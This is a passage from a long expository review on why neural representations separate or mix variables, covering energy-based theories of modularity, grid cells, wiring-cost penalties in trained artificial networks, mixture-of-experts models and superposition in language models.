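Independence is a demanding condition, because variables in the natural world are usually correlated. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that separation requires a weaker condition, which depends mainly on whether the variables can reach their extremes at the same time.

Consider two variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which average zero and are uncorrelated. A mixed neuron might respond to their sum, and two separate neurons to one variable each:

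$$z = s_1 + s_2 + b, \qquad z' = s_1 + b', \qquad z'' = s_2 + b''$$

Each baseline has to be just high enough to keep the firing rate from going below zero, so it equals the lowest value of the rest of the expression with the sign reversed. The average squared firing rate of the mixed neuron is

$$\langle z^2 \rangle = \langle s_1^2 \rangle + \langle s_2^2 \rangle + b^2$$

where the angle brackets denote an average. The terms that contain $s_1 s_2$ or a single variable disappear, because the variables are uncorrelated and average zero. For the two separate neurons, the total is

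$$\langle z'^2 \rangle + \langle z''^2 \rangle = \langle s_1^2 \rangle + \langle s_2^2 \rangle + b'^2 + b''^2$$

The two expressions differ only in their baselines, so mixing saves energy when

$$b^2 < b'^2 + b''^2$$

Now let both variables run from −1 to 1. Each separate neuron needs a baseline of 1, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1 = 2. The left-hand side depends on which combinations occur. If every combination is possible, the points $(s_1, s_2)$ fill a square. Both variables can then be −1 at once, so the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, and $b^2$ is 4. This is more than 2, so separate neurons use less energy.

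Suppose instead that one variable has to be near zero whenever the other is extreme, so that $|s_1| + |s_2|$ never exceeds 1. The points then fill a diamond, and the lowest sum is −1, so the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1. Since 1 is less than 2, mixing uses less energy, although each variable has the same range as before.

One mixed neuron is not enough to recover both variables, because many pairs of values have the same sum. A complete code needs a second neuron that responds to the difference, $s_1 - s_2$. Giving both neurons weights of $1/\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1 keeps the total variance the same as with separate neurons. Their squared baselines then add up to 4 for the square and 1 for the diamond, so the comparison has the same result as before.

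Squaring the firing rates is also a simplification, since a neuron that fires twice as many spikes should use about twice as much energy on them, not four times as much. If energy is proportional to firing rate, the two mixed neurons use 2.83 units for the square and 1.41 for the diamond, while the two separate neurons use 2 for either shape. Dorrell and colleagues show more generally that the variables' joint range matters even without squaring.

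### The general condition

Dorrell and colleagues proved a necessary and sufficient condition for separate neurons to be best in their linear model, for any number of variables. The condition compares two shapes on a plot of every combination of values that occurs. The first is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The second is an ellipse centered on the average, whose size depends on how far each variable falls below its average and whose tilt depends on the correlations. Separate neurons are best if the whole ellipse lies inside the first shape. If any part sticks out, at least some neurons should mix variables.

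In the two-variable example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not inside the diamond. If all four corners of the square are cut equally, the circle still fits until about 17 percent of the square's area is gone. The best code stays the same up to that point, after which mixing saves energy.

Correlation alone therefore need not lead to mixing. Even if two variables usually rise and fall together, neurons still need baselines for the rare cases if the variables occasionally take every combination of extreme values. An animal's speed and the sharpness of its turns may not take every such combination, because an animal running at full speed cannot turn sharply. Representing both with the same neurons might therefore save energy.

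Dorrell and colleagues built two datasets that differed by a single point at a corner. The best code used separate neurons when the point was included and mixed neurons when it was left out. A brain is unlikely to be this sensitive, and the result depends on assuming that neurons represent every value perfectly. When the researchers allowed small errors, the code ignored points that almost never occurred. It is therefore unclear how rare an event can be and still affect real neurons. Neurons in the food-restricted mice also gave up precision to save energy, which the exact condition does not allow.

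### Codes that need no baseline

The original proof by Whittington and colleagues had a more serious gap. It was meant to cover every code from which a later layer could recover the variables by weighted sums, but in a correction the researchers explain that it holds only if the firing rates are themselves weighted sums of the variables plus a baseline. They give an example of a mixed code that doesn't meet this condition and uses half as much energy as the best code that does (2/3 of a unit instead of 4/3).

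The lower-energy code uses pairs of neurons. One neuron in a pair fires in proportion to $s_1 + s_2$ when this sum is positive and is silent otherwise. Its partner fires only when the sum is negative. Another pair does the same for $s_1 - s_2$. At any moment, at least one neuron in each pair is silent, so neither needs a baseline, and the argument for separating the variables no longer applies.

If one pair represents $s_1$ and the other $s_2$, the energy is also 2/3, so in this example saving energy favours neither the mixed code nor the separate one. The example is relevant to real brains because they contain such pairs, as in the retina, where some cells respond when light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. For codes of this kind, the claim that limiting energy separates variables rests on experiments with trained networks.

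### Tests in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues trained nonlinear networks on a task modelled on the visual system's separate pathways for what an object is and where it is. Each picture had a single lit pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel (the "where") and which of nine positions it had within that region (the "what"). Activity could not be negative, and training penalised both activity and strong connections.

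When every combination of what and where was equally common, units in the hidden layer specialised in one or the other, but only with the biological constraints. Removing combinations at the corners of the range, where both variables were extreme, made the units increasingly mixed, while removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlating the two variables while keeping all the corners caused less mixing than removing corners, even when both changes made the variables equally informative about each other.

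The same pattern appeared in networks that had to reproduce a set of variables and in one that learned from realistic images. These results matter because the proof does not cover nonlinear networks. They also support the joint range as the main influence, since if only statistical dependence mattered, variables that were equally informative about each other would always be mixed equally.

Variables that change over time can also miss some combinations of extreme values. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, to produce two waves at once. If one wave is exactly twice as fast as the other and both start at their peak, the fast wave is back at its peak whenever the slow one reaches its lowest point, so they are never at their lowest together. In that case, individual units represented both waves. When neither frequency was a multiple of the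 other, the waves came close enough to every combination of extremes that separate units represented each wave.

### Grid cells near rewards

Grid cells provide the closest link to recordings from animals. These neurons lie in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, and each fires at many places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In 2019, two research groups studied how the pattern changes when some places contain rewards. Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo found that rewards rotated it, but the cells still represented only position. Boccara and colleagues found that the pattern warped towards the rewards, so the cells represented both position and reward.

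Whittington and colleagues attributed the difference to the arrangement of rewards. In Boccara's experiment, rewards stayed in the same places throughout a day. In Butler's, periods with a fixed reward location alternated with periods in which rewards appeared at random. But position and reward were not independent in either experiment, because even in Butler's some places were much more likely to contain a reward. The original theory should therefore have predicted mixing in both.

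The condition on range resolves this. In Butler's experiment, every combination of position and reward could occur, though some were much more common, whereas in Boccara's many combinations never occurred. Dorrell and colleagues tested the explanation in simple recurrent networks that had to keep track of their own position and their distance and direction from a reward. As the researchers increased the share of rooms with fixed rewards, position and reward stayed in separate units, and the units became mixed only when every room had fixed rewards.

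The theory explains results that were already known, and the two experiments differed in other ways. Whittington and colleagues point out, for example, that the animals in the warping experiment ran between rewards along stereotyped routes. A stronger test would scatter the rewards on only a small share of trials and keep everything else the same. If the theory is right, those trials should be enough to keep the grid cells purely spatial, unless the trials are so rare that the brain ignores them.

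### Two reasons for mixed selectivity

Many neuroscientists explain mixed selectivity by its usefulness for computation. Suppose an animal should press a lever if it sees a light or hears a tone, but not both. A neuron that only adds up inputs from one neuron that fires for the light and another that fires for the tone cannot signal when to press. It can if it also receives input from a neuron that fires only for the combination. Mixed neurons like this let later neurons learn many different rules.

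Saving energy is a second reason for neurons to mix variables, and it applies even when the animal never has to combine them. If the variables do not reach their extremes together, mixing can lower the baselines. Saving energy can also explain neurons that respond to a plain sum of two variables. Such neurons do not help with the lever problem, because adding their responses only produces another sum of the same variables. Dorrell and colleagues do not claim that energy explains all mixing. They think computation is probably a key reason for it in the cerebellum and in the mushroom body, a centre for learning in the insect brain.

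Some neurons that appear to respond to several variables may represent only one. In another simulation by Dorrell and colleagues, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit represented just one object. If an experimenter had known about only two of the objects, units representing the third would have seemed to respond to both, because its position was correlated with theirs. Apparent mixed selectivity is therefore ambiguous evidence against specialisation, particularly in freely moving animals, where researchers can rarely record every relevant variable.

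The theory predicts mixing as well as separation, so it does not imply that pressure to save energy generally makes brains more specialised. In the linear model, whether neurons mix or separate variables depends on which combinations of variables the animal encounters, not on the relative weight of the penalties on activity and connection strength. The theory of modularly varying goals also traces modules to the structure of the environment, but it requires tasks to change over generations, whereas this theory requires only a suitable range of experiences.

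### From separate codes to separate wiring

The theory concerns what single neurons respond to and doesn't assign them positions. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, changes neither the activity nor the connection strengths, so an energy penalty cannot favour either arrangement. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) make this distinction themselves in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* They use energy limits and non-negative firing to explain the tuning of single neurons, and the need to keep axons short to explain why neurons with similar tuning cluster together.

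A separated code does not guarantee structural modules either. In the task with six variables, each hidden unit represented a single variable, but the inputs and outputs were mixtures of the variables. Each unit had to draw on many inputs and contribute to many outputs, so the wiring had no obvious division. Conversely, some artificial networks that learn under a penalty on connection length have modular wiring but units that each respond to several variables.

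Separate codes can nevertheless divide the wiring. Whittington and colleagues found that in networks with several hidden layers, every layer could separate the variables. Connections between units for different variables then serve no purpose, and a penalty on connection strength removes them, leaving a distinct subnetwork for each variable. This requires the separation to continue through several stages of processing, but when the task was nonlinear, only the later layers separated the variables. Brains also have to combine variables to act, which requires links between the subnetworks.

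### Modular wiring in a predictive network

A 2026 model addresses wiring more directly, through the question of how much extra signalling energy a modular network needs. It uses predictive coding, in which neurons cancel the part of their input that other neurons can predict, so they spend less energy on information the network already has. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (2022) found that recurrent networks learn to do this when training rewards them for saving energy.

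In the model by Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Response time of lateral predictive coding and benefits of modular structures*, each unit receives an input and subtracts predictions from other units. Once the activity has settled,

$$x_i = s_i - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}x_j$$

where $s_i$ is the input to unit $i$, $x_i$ is its activity, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$. Energy is the average total size of the activities, regardless of sign, so this model does not require firing rates to be positive. The researchers searched for the connection strengths that used the least energy while keeping the responses to slightly different inputs equally distinguishable. The networks also learned to detect a pattern hidden in noise.

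In this model, such a network can use the minimum energy and still respond quickly. Many sets of connections reached that minimum, and some had a response time of only about 1.1, on a scale where 1 is the fastest possible. Others can be slow, because the units keep correcting one another before they settle. One network of ten units had a response time of 97.

Cai and colleagues next required a response time of at most about 1.1 and compared three ways of connecting 20 units. In the first, every unit connected to all the others. In the second, the units formed two modules of ten with no links between them. In the third, two modules of eleven shared two units. The researchers tested two levels of how distinguishable the responses had to be, and the table shows the results for the lower one.

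| Wiring | Connections | Energy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fully connected | 380 | 2.119 |
| Two separate modules | 180 | 2.157 |
| Two modules sharing two units | 218 | 2.130 |

Splitting the network removed more than half of its connections and raised the energy by only 1.8 percent. With two shared units, the increase was 0.5 percent. All three networks could still detect the hidden pattern. The table leaves out the energy needed to maintain connections, and including even a small amount per connection would make the modular networks use less energy overall. For the two separate modules, that amount would have to exceed about 0.0002 units per connection, or a hundredth of a percent of the network's signalling energy.

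The model supports a combined role for metabolic and wiring constraints. Signalling energy alone slightly favoured the fully connected network, while a modest penalty on connections would favour the modular ones. But Cai and colleagues imposed the modules from the start, so the model does not show that they would evolve. They also have not yet tested sparse networks with randomly placed connections. If those do as well as the modular networks, the saving comes from having fewer connections, whether or not they form modules.

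## Artificial networks trained with wiring and energy costs

Cai and colleagues divided their networks into modules before they measured the energy. Other researchers leave the wiring open, add a connection cost to the training of an artificial network, and see whether modules form. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the right ones and repeatedly adjusts every connection a little to reduce the error. With a connection cost, it reduces the sum

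$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma L_{\text{cost}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error, $L_{\text{cost}}$ is the penalty on connections, and $\gamma$ sets how much error is acceptable to save a given amount of wiring.

In 1992, Jacobs and Jordan gave the units of a network positions and made training favour short connections. The networks became more modular and tended to split a task into its subtasks. Bullinaria did not reproduce the result with other learning rules. Many different networks can solve the same task, and the learning rule influences which one training finds, so the modules may have depended on the rule as well as on the wiring cost. Clune and colleagues later evolved their networks instead of training them, so their experiment could not show whether such a cost also produces modules during learning.

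### Distance and communicability

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, studied the question again with many more networks. Each had 100 recurrent units, evenly spaced in a 5 by 5 by 4 box. The memory task presented a goal in one corner of a three-by-three grid for 20 time steps, then nothing for 10 steps, and then two options for 20 steps. The network had to choose the option closer to the goal.

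The penalty multiplied three quantities for every connection and added up the results:

$$L_{\text{cost}} = \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|\,D_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

$W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $C_{ij}$ is their communicability, which measures how easily signals can pass between them by any route. To calculate it, one first divides each connection's strength by $\sqrt{s_i s_j}$, where $s_i$ is the total strength of unit $i$'s connections. If $A$ is the matrix of these rescaled strengths, then

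$$C = e^{A} = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{A^3}{6} + \dots$$

The entries of $A$ represent direct connections, those of $A^2$ represent all two-step routes, and so on for higher powers, with longer routes counting for less. Two units can therefore have some communicability without a direct connection. In a row of three units with equally strong links, communicability is 0.83 between neighbours and 0.27 between the two ends.

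Achterberg and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with this penalty and 1,000 with an ordinary sparsity penalty, which adds up connection strengths regardless of where the units are. They varied the penalty's strength within both groups. The spatially embedded networks were more modular, with the two groups' averages about one standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 1.07).

This is a large effect by the standards of psychology, but the groups still overlap. If modularity follows a bell curve with the same spread in each group, the two curves share about 59 percent of their area. A randomly chosen spatial network would be more modular than a randomly chosen sparse one 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. The penalty makes modular networks more likely, but a network can be just as modular without it.

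Units with similar functions also tended to be close together, but individual units had mixed selectivity, responding to both the goal and the options. Achterberg and colleagues describe this code as energetically efficient. However, training penalized connections and not activity, so the result does not test the theory that saving energy determines when neurons mix variables.

### Which part of the penalty does the work

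Communicability, unlike distance, has no obvious link to wiring cost, because a connection takes the same amount of material whether or not other routes join its two ends. Béna and Goodman (2025) point out in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that research that obtained modules by minimising connection costs had to add another penalty or training technique. If the addition produced the modules, the results would provide little evidence about the effect of wiring cost.

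A small example suggests that communicability does not favour modules in any simple way. If every link in the two triangles joined by a single link has the same strength and length, the communicability of linked units is between 0.57 and 0.64 inside the triangles, where signals can also go through the third unit, and 0.38 across the link joining them. The penalty is therefore lowest for the one link between modules. Training with this term could still create modules, because changing one connection also changes the communicability of other pairs, but the example gives no reason to expect it.

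In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) tested the terms separately and used the entropy of the connection strengths to study the form that modularity takes. Entropy is high when a network spreads its strength evenly over its connections and low when a few connections hold most of it. For four equal connections, the usual (Shannon) entropy is 2 bits. If one connection holds 97 percent of the strength and the others hold 1 percent each, it is 0.24 bits.

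Networks with the sparsity penalty also became more modular during training, but the modular ones had high entropy. In the spatially embedded networks, higher modularity went with lower entropy. Sheeran and colleagues conclude that a sparsity penalty allows many different modular arrangements, while a spatial penalty allows far fewer. Networks with a penalty on distance alone had the lowest entropy of all, so the distance penalty appears to limit the possible arrangements. The same contrast appeared in spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses as neurons do, when they were trained to recognise spoken digits, so it is not specific to one task or one type of unit.

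Distance still left most of the variation in connection strength unexplained. The correlation between a connection's strength and its length was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, so length accounted for 18 percent of the variation and then only 8 percent. The spatial networks also became more symmetrical, with connections of similar strength in both directions, probably because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A. Brains are less symmetrical. Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz noted that in the fly, connections between two regions are often much stronger in one direction than the other.

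Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about distance and modularity in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*. They trained spiking networks with 128 units on the same spoken digits, but let training move the units on a plane. The farther apart two units were, the longer a signal took to pass between them. One group of networks had a penalty on connection strength multiplied by distance, without communicability. Another had positions but only a sparsity penalty, and a third had adjustable delays and no positions. They divided all distances by the average distance, so that the distance penalty was about as strong overall as the sparsity penalty and networks could not avoid it by moving all their units closer together.

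As the penalty grew, modularity rose steadily in the networks penalized for distance. In the other two groups, it rose at first but peaked before the penalty reached its highest value. A connection penalty can therefore increase modularity without communicability. The contrast is less informative at the highest penalty, because the recurrent connections in the networks without a distance penalty no longer affected accuracy, even when all of them were removed. The modularity of those connections therefore hardly matters. The networks penalized for distance also had less clustering than the others, even though their modularity kept rising.

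### Where the units sit

Training can shorten connections by changing which ones exist or by moving the units. Moving the units resembles the placement of brain areas, and neither can create structural modules.

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied brain-inspired modular training to networks with 400 recurrent units on a 20-by-20 grid. The networks learned 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks shared subtasks, such as remembering a stimulus. Training added a distance term to an ordinary sparsity penalty and occasionally swapped the positions of two units if this shortened the connections. Without swaps, training tends to get stuck, because a network that already performs well with long connections would have to get worse before it could replace them with short ones.

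In the networks with the distance penalty, only about 100 of the 400 units remained important, most of them near the middle of the grid. Liu and colleagues grouped these units by the tasks in which they were active and found that units of the same group were neighbours much more often than with shuffled positions. Networks with the sparsity penalty or no penalty did not differ from shuffled ones in this respect. Most of the remaining connections in the distance-penalty networks were short, but a second, smaller peak appeared at longer distances, probably from connections between groups. These networks also combined accuracy with short wiring better than the others did. On a harder set of 84 tasks, they formed similar spatial groups but balanced accuracy and sparsity only about as well as networks with the sparsity penalty.

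The failure of the sparse networks is not very surprising, because nothing in their training depended on the positions of their units. They could contain the same groups, with the same dense connections inside them, scattered across the grid. The comparison shows that a distance cost brings units with similar functions together, but Liu and colleagues did not measure whether it also separates the wiring into groups more than sparsity does.

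Models of the visual system have produced a similar result with a different objective. In topographic models, units lie on a flat sheet, as in the cortex. Margalit and colleagues (2024) trained a vision network with an objective that rewarded neighbouring units for responding alike. An early layer developed a smooth map of preferred edge angles, and a later one developed patches for categories such as faces. Both resemble maps in the primate brain. TopoLM, a language model from the same year, used a comparable objective and formed clusters of units that matched the organisation of the human language system. But these objectives directly reward much of the clustering that the models are meant to explain. They also do not penalise wiring, and a smooth map need not have modules with borders.

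In 2022, Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut used an actual wiring cost and obtained areas for faces, objects and scenes, but only when they also set realistic limits on which connections could excite and which could inhibit. In the networks of Mészáros and colleagues, maps appeared even without a cost on distance. Sounds of similar frequency came to affect units in similar places because distance determined the timing of signals. Saving time can therefore organise a sheet of units much as saving material does, as Cajal's laws would suggest, and a map alone is not enough to tell which of the two produced it.

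### Network size and the strength of the penalty

If saving wire matters more in larger brains, a connection cost should have a stronger effect in larger networks. Aslan and Nitschke (2025), in *Paying the Price for Reach*, trained networks of 50, 100 and 200 units with the penalty on connection strength, distance and communicability. The task required remembering which of four seasons it was and deciding whether to eat food that came in one of six colours. Yellow food was safe all year, for instance, and red only in autumn. They trained 20 networks for each combination of network size and penalty strength, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.25.

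Stronger penalties gave shorter connections, although a few long ones usually remained. In the networks of 100 and 200 units, Q rose with the penalty, reaching about 0.15 to 0.18. The networks of 50 units had a Q of about 0.26 under weak penalties, and as the penalty grew, their Q fell and then rose. Under weak penalties, the smallest networks were therefore the most modular, the opposite of the trend that Puxeddu and colleagues inferred for mammals.

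Both comparisons are hard to interpret because they use Q rather than Qm. Fewer connections per unit could explain part of the smallest networks' lead and part of the rise in Q in the larger networks, where total connection strength fell steeply as the penalty grew. A comparison with networks that had only a sparsity penalty would have helped separate the effects of distance and sparsity.

The accuracy results are more useful because they bear on Wentworth's objection that a connection cost would have to be finely balanced. Average accuracy never fell below 88 percent, although the strongest penalty was 25 times the weakest. Aslan and Nitschke recommend a penalty between 0.05 and 0.10, which made the networks both accurate and economical, but networks outside this range did not fail. On this task, at least, the penalty can vary widely without destroying performance. However, the task was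 easy. Eight of the 24 combinations of season and colour were safe, so if all were equally common, a network that always refused to eat would be right 67 percent of the time.

### Networks with the distances of a human brain

Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, used a more brain-like layout than a box of evenly spaced units. They assigned each of 100 units to a region of the left half of the human cortex. The networks received a stimulus, held it in memory, and had to respond when one of three later stimuli matched it.

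The researchers trained 100 networks of each of three kinds. The unconstrained networks received input and produced output through all units. In the masked networks, input entered only through 14 units representing visual regions, and output came only from 27 units in the default mode network. The third kind had the same restrictions plus a penalty based on the real distances between the regions. All three kinds had the same general penalty on strong connections.

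Unconstrained networks reached an accuracy of 92 percent, compared with 76 percent for those with cortical distances. The distances did not cause this difference, because the masked networks, which lacked them, reached only 74 percent. Distances even seemed to help with learning, since performance leveled off after about 11,700 rounds of training in networks that had them, compared with 21,200 in the masked networks. The unconstrained networks needed only 4,000.

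Beyh and colleagues then compared the networks with brain scans of 100 adults doing a different memory task. They measured how much of the variation in the scans each network's five main activity patterns could account for. Because any five patterns account for some of it, they expressed the result as the number of standard deviations above the average of 1,000 random sets of five. The networks with cortical distances scored 5.5, and the other two kinds scored about zero.

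Part of this success comes from smoothness, the tendency of neighbouring units to be active together. Brain regions show this tendency, so any network that shares it will have an advantage. To measure this advantage, the researchers rotated the positions over the surface of the cortex, so that regions kept close neighbours but ended up in the wrong places, and retrained the networks from the start. Networks with 200 rotated layouts scored 3.4 on average, about 62 percent of the original score. None of these layouts did as well as the real one, so the actual positions of the regions also matter, but most of the advantage over the other networks came from smoothness.

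The task also contributed. Early in training, the networks' connections followed the distance rule most closely, but the networks could neither do the task nor predict brain activity. As they learned, they departed from the rule, gained some long connections, and developed hubs and more clustering. Even so, most of the brain activity that the trained networks could predict was predictable from either their activity during the task or their responses to random noise, so the predictions depended largely on their wiring rather than on what they were processing at the time.

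The main difficulty for the cost explanation is that this penalty is lowest when connection strengths correlate perfectly with how close the regions are, so it is not a wiring cost. Doubling every strength leaves the correlation unchanged, and because inhibitory connections count as negative, a strong inhibitory connection between distant regions can lower this part of the penalty. The experiment shows that a preference for nearby partners makes activity more brain-like, whatever the reason for the preference. It provides little evidence about modules, because Beyh and colleagues saw signs of them in the units between input and output but did not test whether they matched the modules of the human cortex.

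*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) reports that recurrent networks learn better when they are built with measured data from the visual cortex of mice. Because these networks start with biological wiring, they can show what that wiring is good for but not how it arose.

### When structural modules become specialised

Even if a connection cost produces modules, they need not do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman studied this by building the modules themselves and controlling how many connections ran between them. In their basic design, the network had two modules of 25 units, and each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. This task suits a division of labour because each module can recognise its own digit and needs to send the other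 module only one bit of information, whether that digit is odd or even.

All possible connections existed inside the modules, and a fraction $p$ of those between them. The share of connections inside modules is then $1/(1+p)$, and the share expected by chance is ½, so

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

With two equal modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate network to read each digit from the activity of one module, silenced a module to see which digit the network could no longer identify, and checked which digit had more influence on a module's activity. They counted a module as specialised if it was much more strongly associated with one digit than with the other.

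All three measures gave similar results. Even when Q was above 0.4, specialisation was weak, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. The formula helps to explain why. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to a $p$ of 0.11, which with 25 units per module leaves about 69 connections in each direction. These can carry far more information about the other module's digit than the one bit the task requires. With a single connection in each direction, Q is 0.498, so reducing the connections from 69 to one greatly limits the information the modules can exchange but raises Q by less than 0.1.

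Béna and Goodman next varied the digits, the resources and the paths of input and output. Modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then reveals much about the other. They specialised more when each module received letters from its own set, so that what one module learned was of little use to the other. A brain similarly receives different kinds of input when it processes sights and sounds.

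Scarcity also favoured specialisation, but which resource mattered depended on the input. When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended on the number of connections between modules, which were a module's only source of information about the other digit. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was weaker and occurred only if each module had too few units to recognise both digits alone. Limiting the number of units through which the modules sent their output also increased specialisation.

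The method of selecting the network's answer had a less obvious effect on specialisation. In the basic design, each module produced an answer and the network used the more confident one. Often a single module ended up providing most of the answers, which required it to have information about both digits. The modules specialised more when both fed a common output instead. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that it is also a division of labour when one module determines the answer and the other supplies information, but their measures don't detect this because they only track which digit a module represents.

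Specialisation could also change from moment to moment. If the modules had many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. It then stayed level with clear, unchanging pictures but kept falling with noisy ones, because each moment brought new information to share. When the digits appeared at different times, a module that was not receiving its own digit began to represent the other module's. An experimenter would therefore call such a module specialised if they recorded only its first response, but might not if they recorded a later one.

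These results make it risky to infer a brain area's function from its place in a connectome. They also suggest that a mild connection cost might not make modules specialise. It might raise Q to a level that biologists would call modular and still leave enough connections for every module to take part in everything. A cost high enough to force specialisation would tend to reduce accuracy, because more connections between the modules made the network more accurate. The experiment used only two small modules and one task, so it cannot show whether connection costs in brains are high enough to force specialisation. That depends on how much information passes between areas compared with how much they need to share, and counting connections does not measure this.

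### What a chosen penalty can show about evolution

In all these studies except Béna and Goodman's, the researchers chose the penalty and its weight. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much wire counts relative to errors, a choice that Clune and colleagues avoided. For an animal, this weighting depends on how many offspring it loses by making more mistakes and how many it loses by growing and feeding more axon. Nobody has measured this, and a penalty of 0.05 on a simulated foraging task has no biological equivalent. Researchers usually choose a range in which networks still learn, so the finding that modular networks can perform well is partly a result of that choice.

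A better way to set the rate would be to raise the penalty until a network used as much wire, relative to the minimum, as a real nervous system does. Under this condition, Rubinov's random networks lost much of their resemblance to the mouse and fly brains. Trained networks might resemble real brains more closely, since their task also determines which connections they need. Networks whose units correspond to real brain regions, like those of Beyh and colleagues, would make this possible to test, because researchers could check region by region whether the right modules appeared.

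Training also differs from evolution in that each network starts with random connections and becomes modular within the equivalent of one lifetime, whereas in the evolutionary simulations the wiring itself is inherited. If brains worked this way, animals could inherit a tendency to remove long or little-used connections, rather than the modules themselves, and develop modules through experience. This cannot fully explain modularity in animals, because much of the brain's division into areas is in place before birth, along with the main fibre tracts between them, when there has been little opportunity to learn a task. The learning rule in these networks also uses precise information about how each connection contributed to an error, and it is uncertain whether brains have anything equivalent. Bullinaria's result suggests that this difference may matter.

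Strength multiplied by distance, that product with communicability included, and a correlation with proximity all lead to networks with more local structure. This variety is somewhat useful, because it suggests that the exact formula is not crucial. But the penalties share a preference for nearby partners rather than a cost, and the way axons grow could give brains the same preference even if long axons had no extra cost. Training a network with a distance penalty cannot distinguish between these two causes, because the same term would represent either one.

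## Artificial networks trained without a wiring cost: which biological explanations carry over

The units in most artificial networks have no physical positions, so their connections have no length for training to shorten. If such a network develops modules, saving wire cannot be the cause. Researchers can therefore use these networks to test how much modularity the other proposed causes produce on their own, as long as training exerts pressures similar to those in evolution.

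### Modules that come from the inputs

Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to compare two noisy signals and report which had the higher average. They measured the correlation between the activity of each pair of units, then searched for highly correlated groups. The network they describe had four modules. The first two tracked the difference between the signals, and the other two became active at the start and end of the waiting period before the decision. Cutting the first module's links to the output reduced accuracy to nearly zero on trials where the first signal was the right answer, but did not change it on the others. Cutting the second module's links had the opposite effect.

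These modules do separate jobs, but they are not structural modules. Two units can be active together without a link between them, for example when both receive the same input.

Shared input turned out to be the main cause. The modules existed before training, when all the weights were random, and Tanner and colleagues traced them to the connections from the input layer. Each unit receives its own mixture of the input signals, and units with similar mixtures respond alike. If units simply add up their inputs, and the inputs are independent and vary equally, the correlation between units $i$ and $j$ is

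$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{w}_j \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ lists the weights from each input to unit $i$. Suppose unit A has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 from two inputs, B has 0.8 and 0.3, and C has 0.1 and 0.9. The correlation is 0.97 between A and B but only 0.22 between A and C, so A and B would fall into one module and C into another. No unit needs a connection to any other for this to happen.

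For random noise sent through the input connections, this formula predicted the correlations almost perfectly. Once the recurrent connections had transformed the activity, its predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with the real values. Grouping the units by their inputs still gave a Q of 0.33 for the network of correlations, far more than random groups of the same sizes did.

The same may be true of the cortex, which receives most of its sensory signals through the thalamus. Cortical regions with similar connections from the thalamus tended to be active together. The correlation between similarity of connections and shared activity was 0.5 in mice and 0.26 in humans, so similar input accounts for about 25 percent of the variation in shared activity in mice and 7 percent in humans. This does not prove that the thalamus causes the shared activity, but it weakens one kind of evidence for the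 cost explanation, because modules found in scans of brain activity may reflect shared input, which requires no pressure to save wire.

### Clusters of weights and built-in experts

Densely connected groups can also form when units have no positions in space. Daniel Filan and others reported in 2021 that trained networks usually divide into clusters of strongly connected units more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Sheeran and colleagues' networks also became more modular when trained with only a sparsity penalty. A distance cost is therefore not necessary for structural modularity in artificial networks, although the networks of Achterberg and colleagues suggest that such a cost increases modularity.

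In many large language models, the most obvious modules are ones that engineers built in. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. This saves computation because the other experts do no work on that token. The need to save computation therefore explains these modules, but it influenced the engineers' design rather than the training.

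Separate experts need not be specialised. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous group, 2026) found that neurons inside experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent specialisation therefore came from the sorting, just as a neuron tested only on recipes would seem to respond only to food.

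### What single neurons in language models respond to

The evidence about single neurons has changed more. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a network, because many respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. On this view, a shortage of neurons makes concepts share them, much as pressure to save gates made Kashtan and Alon's circuits share parts.

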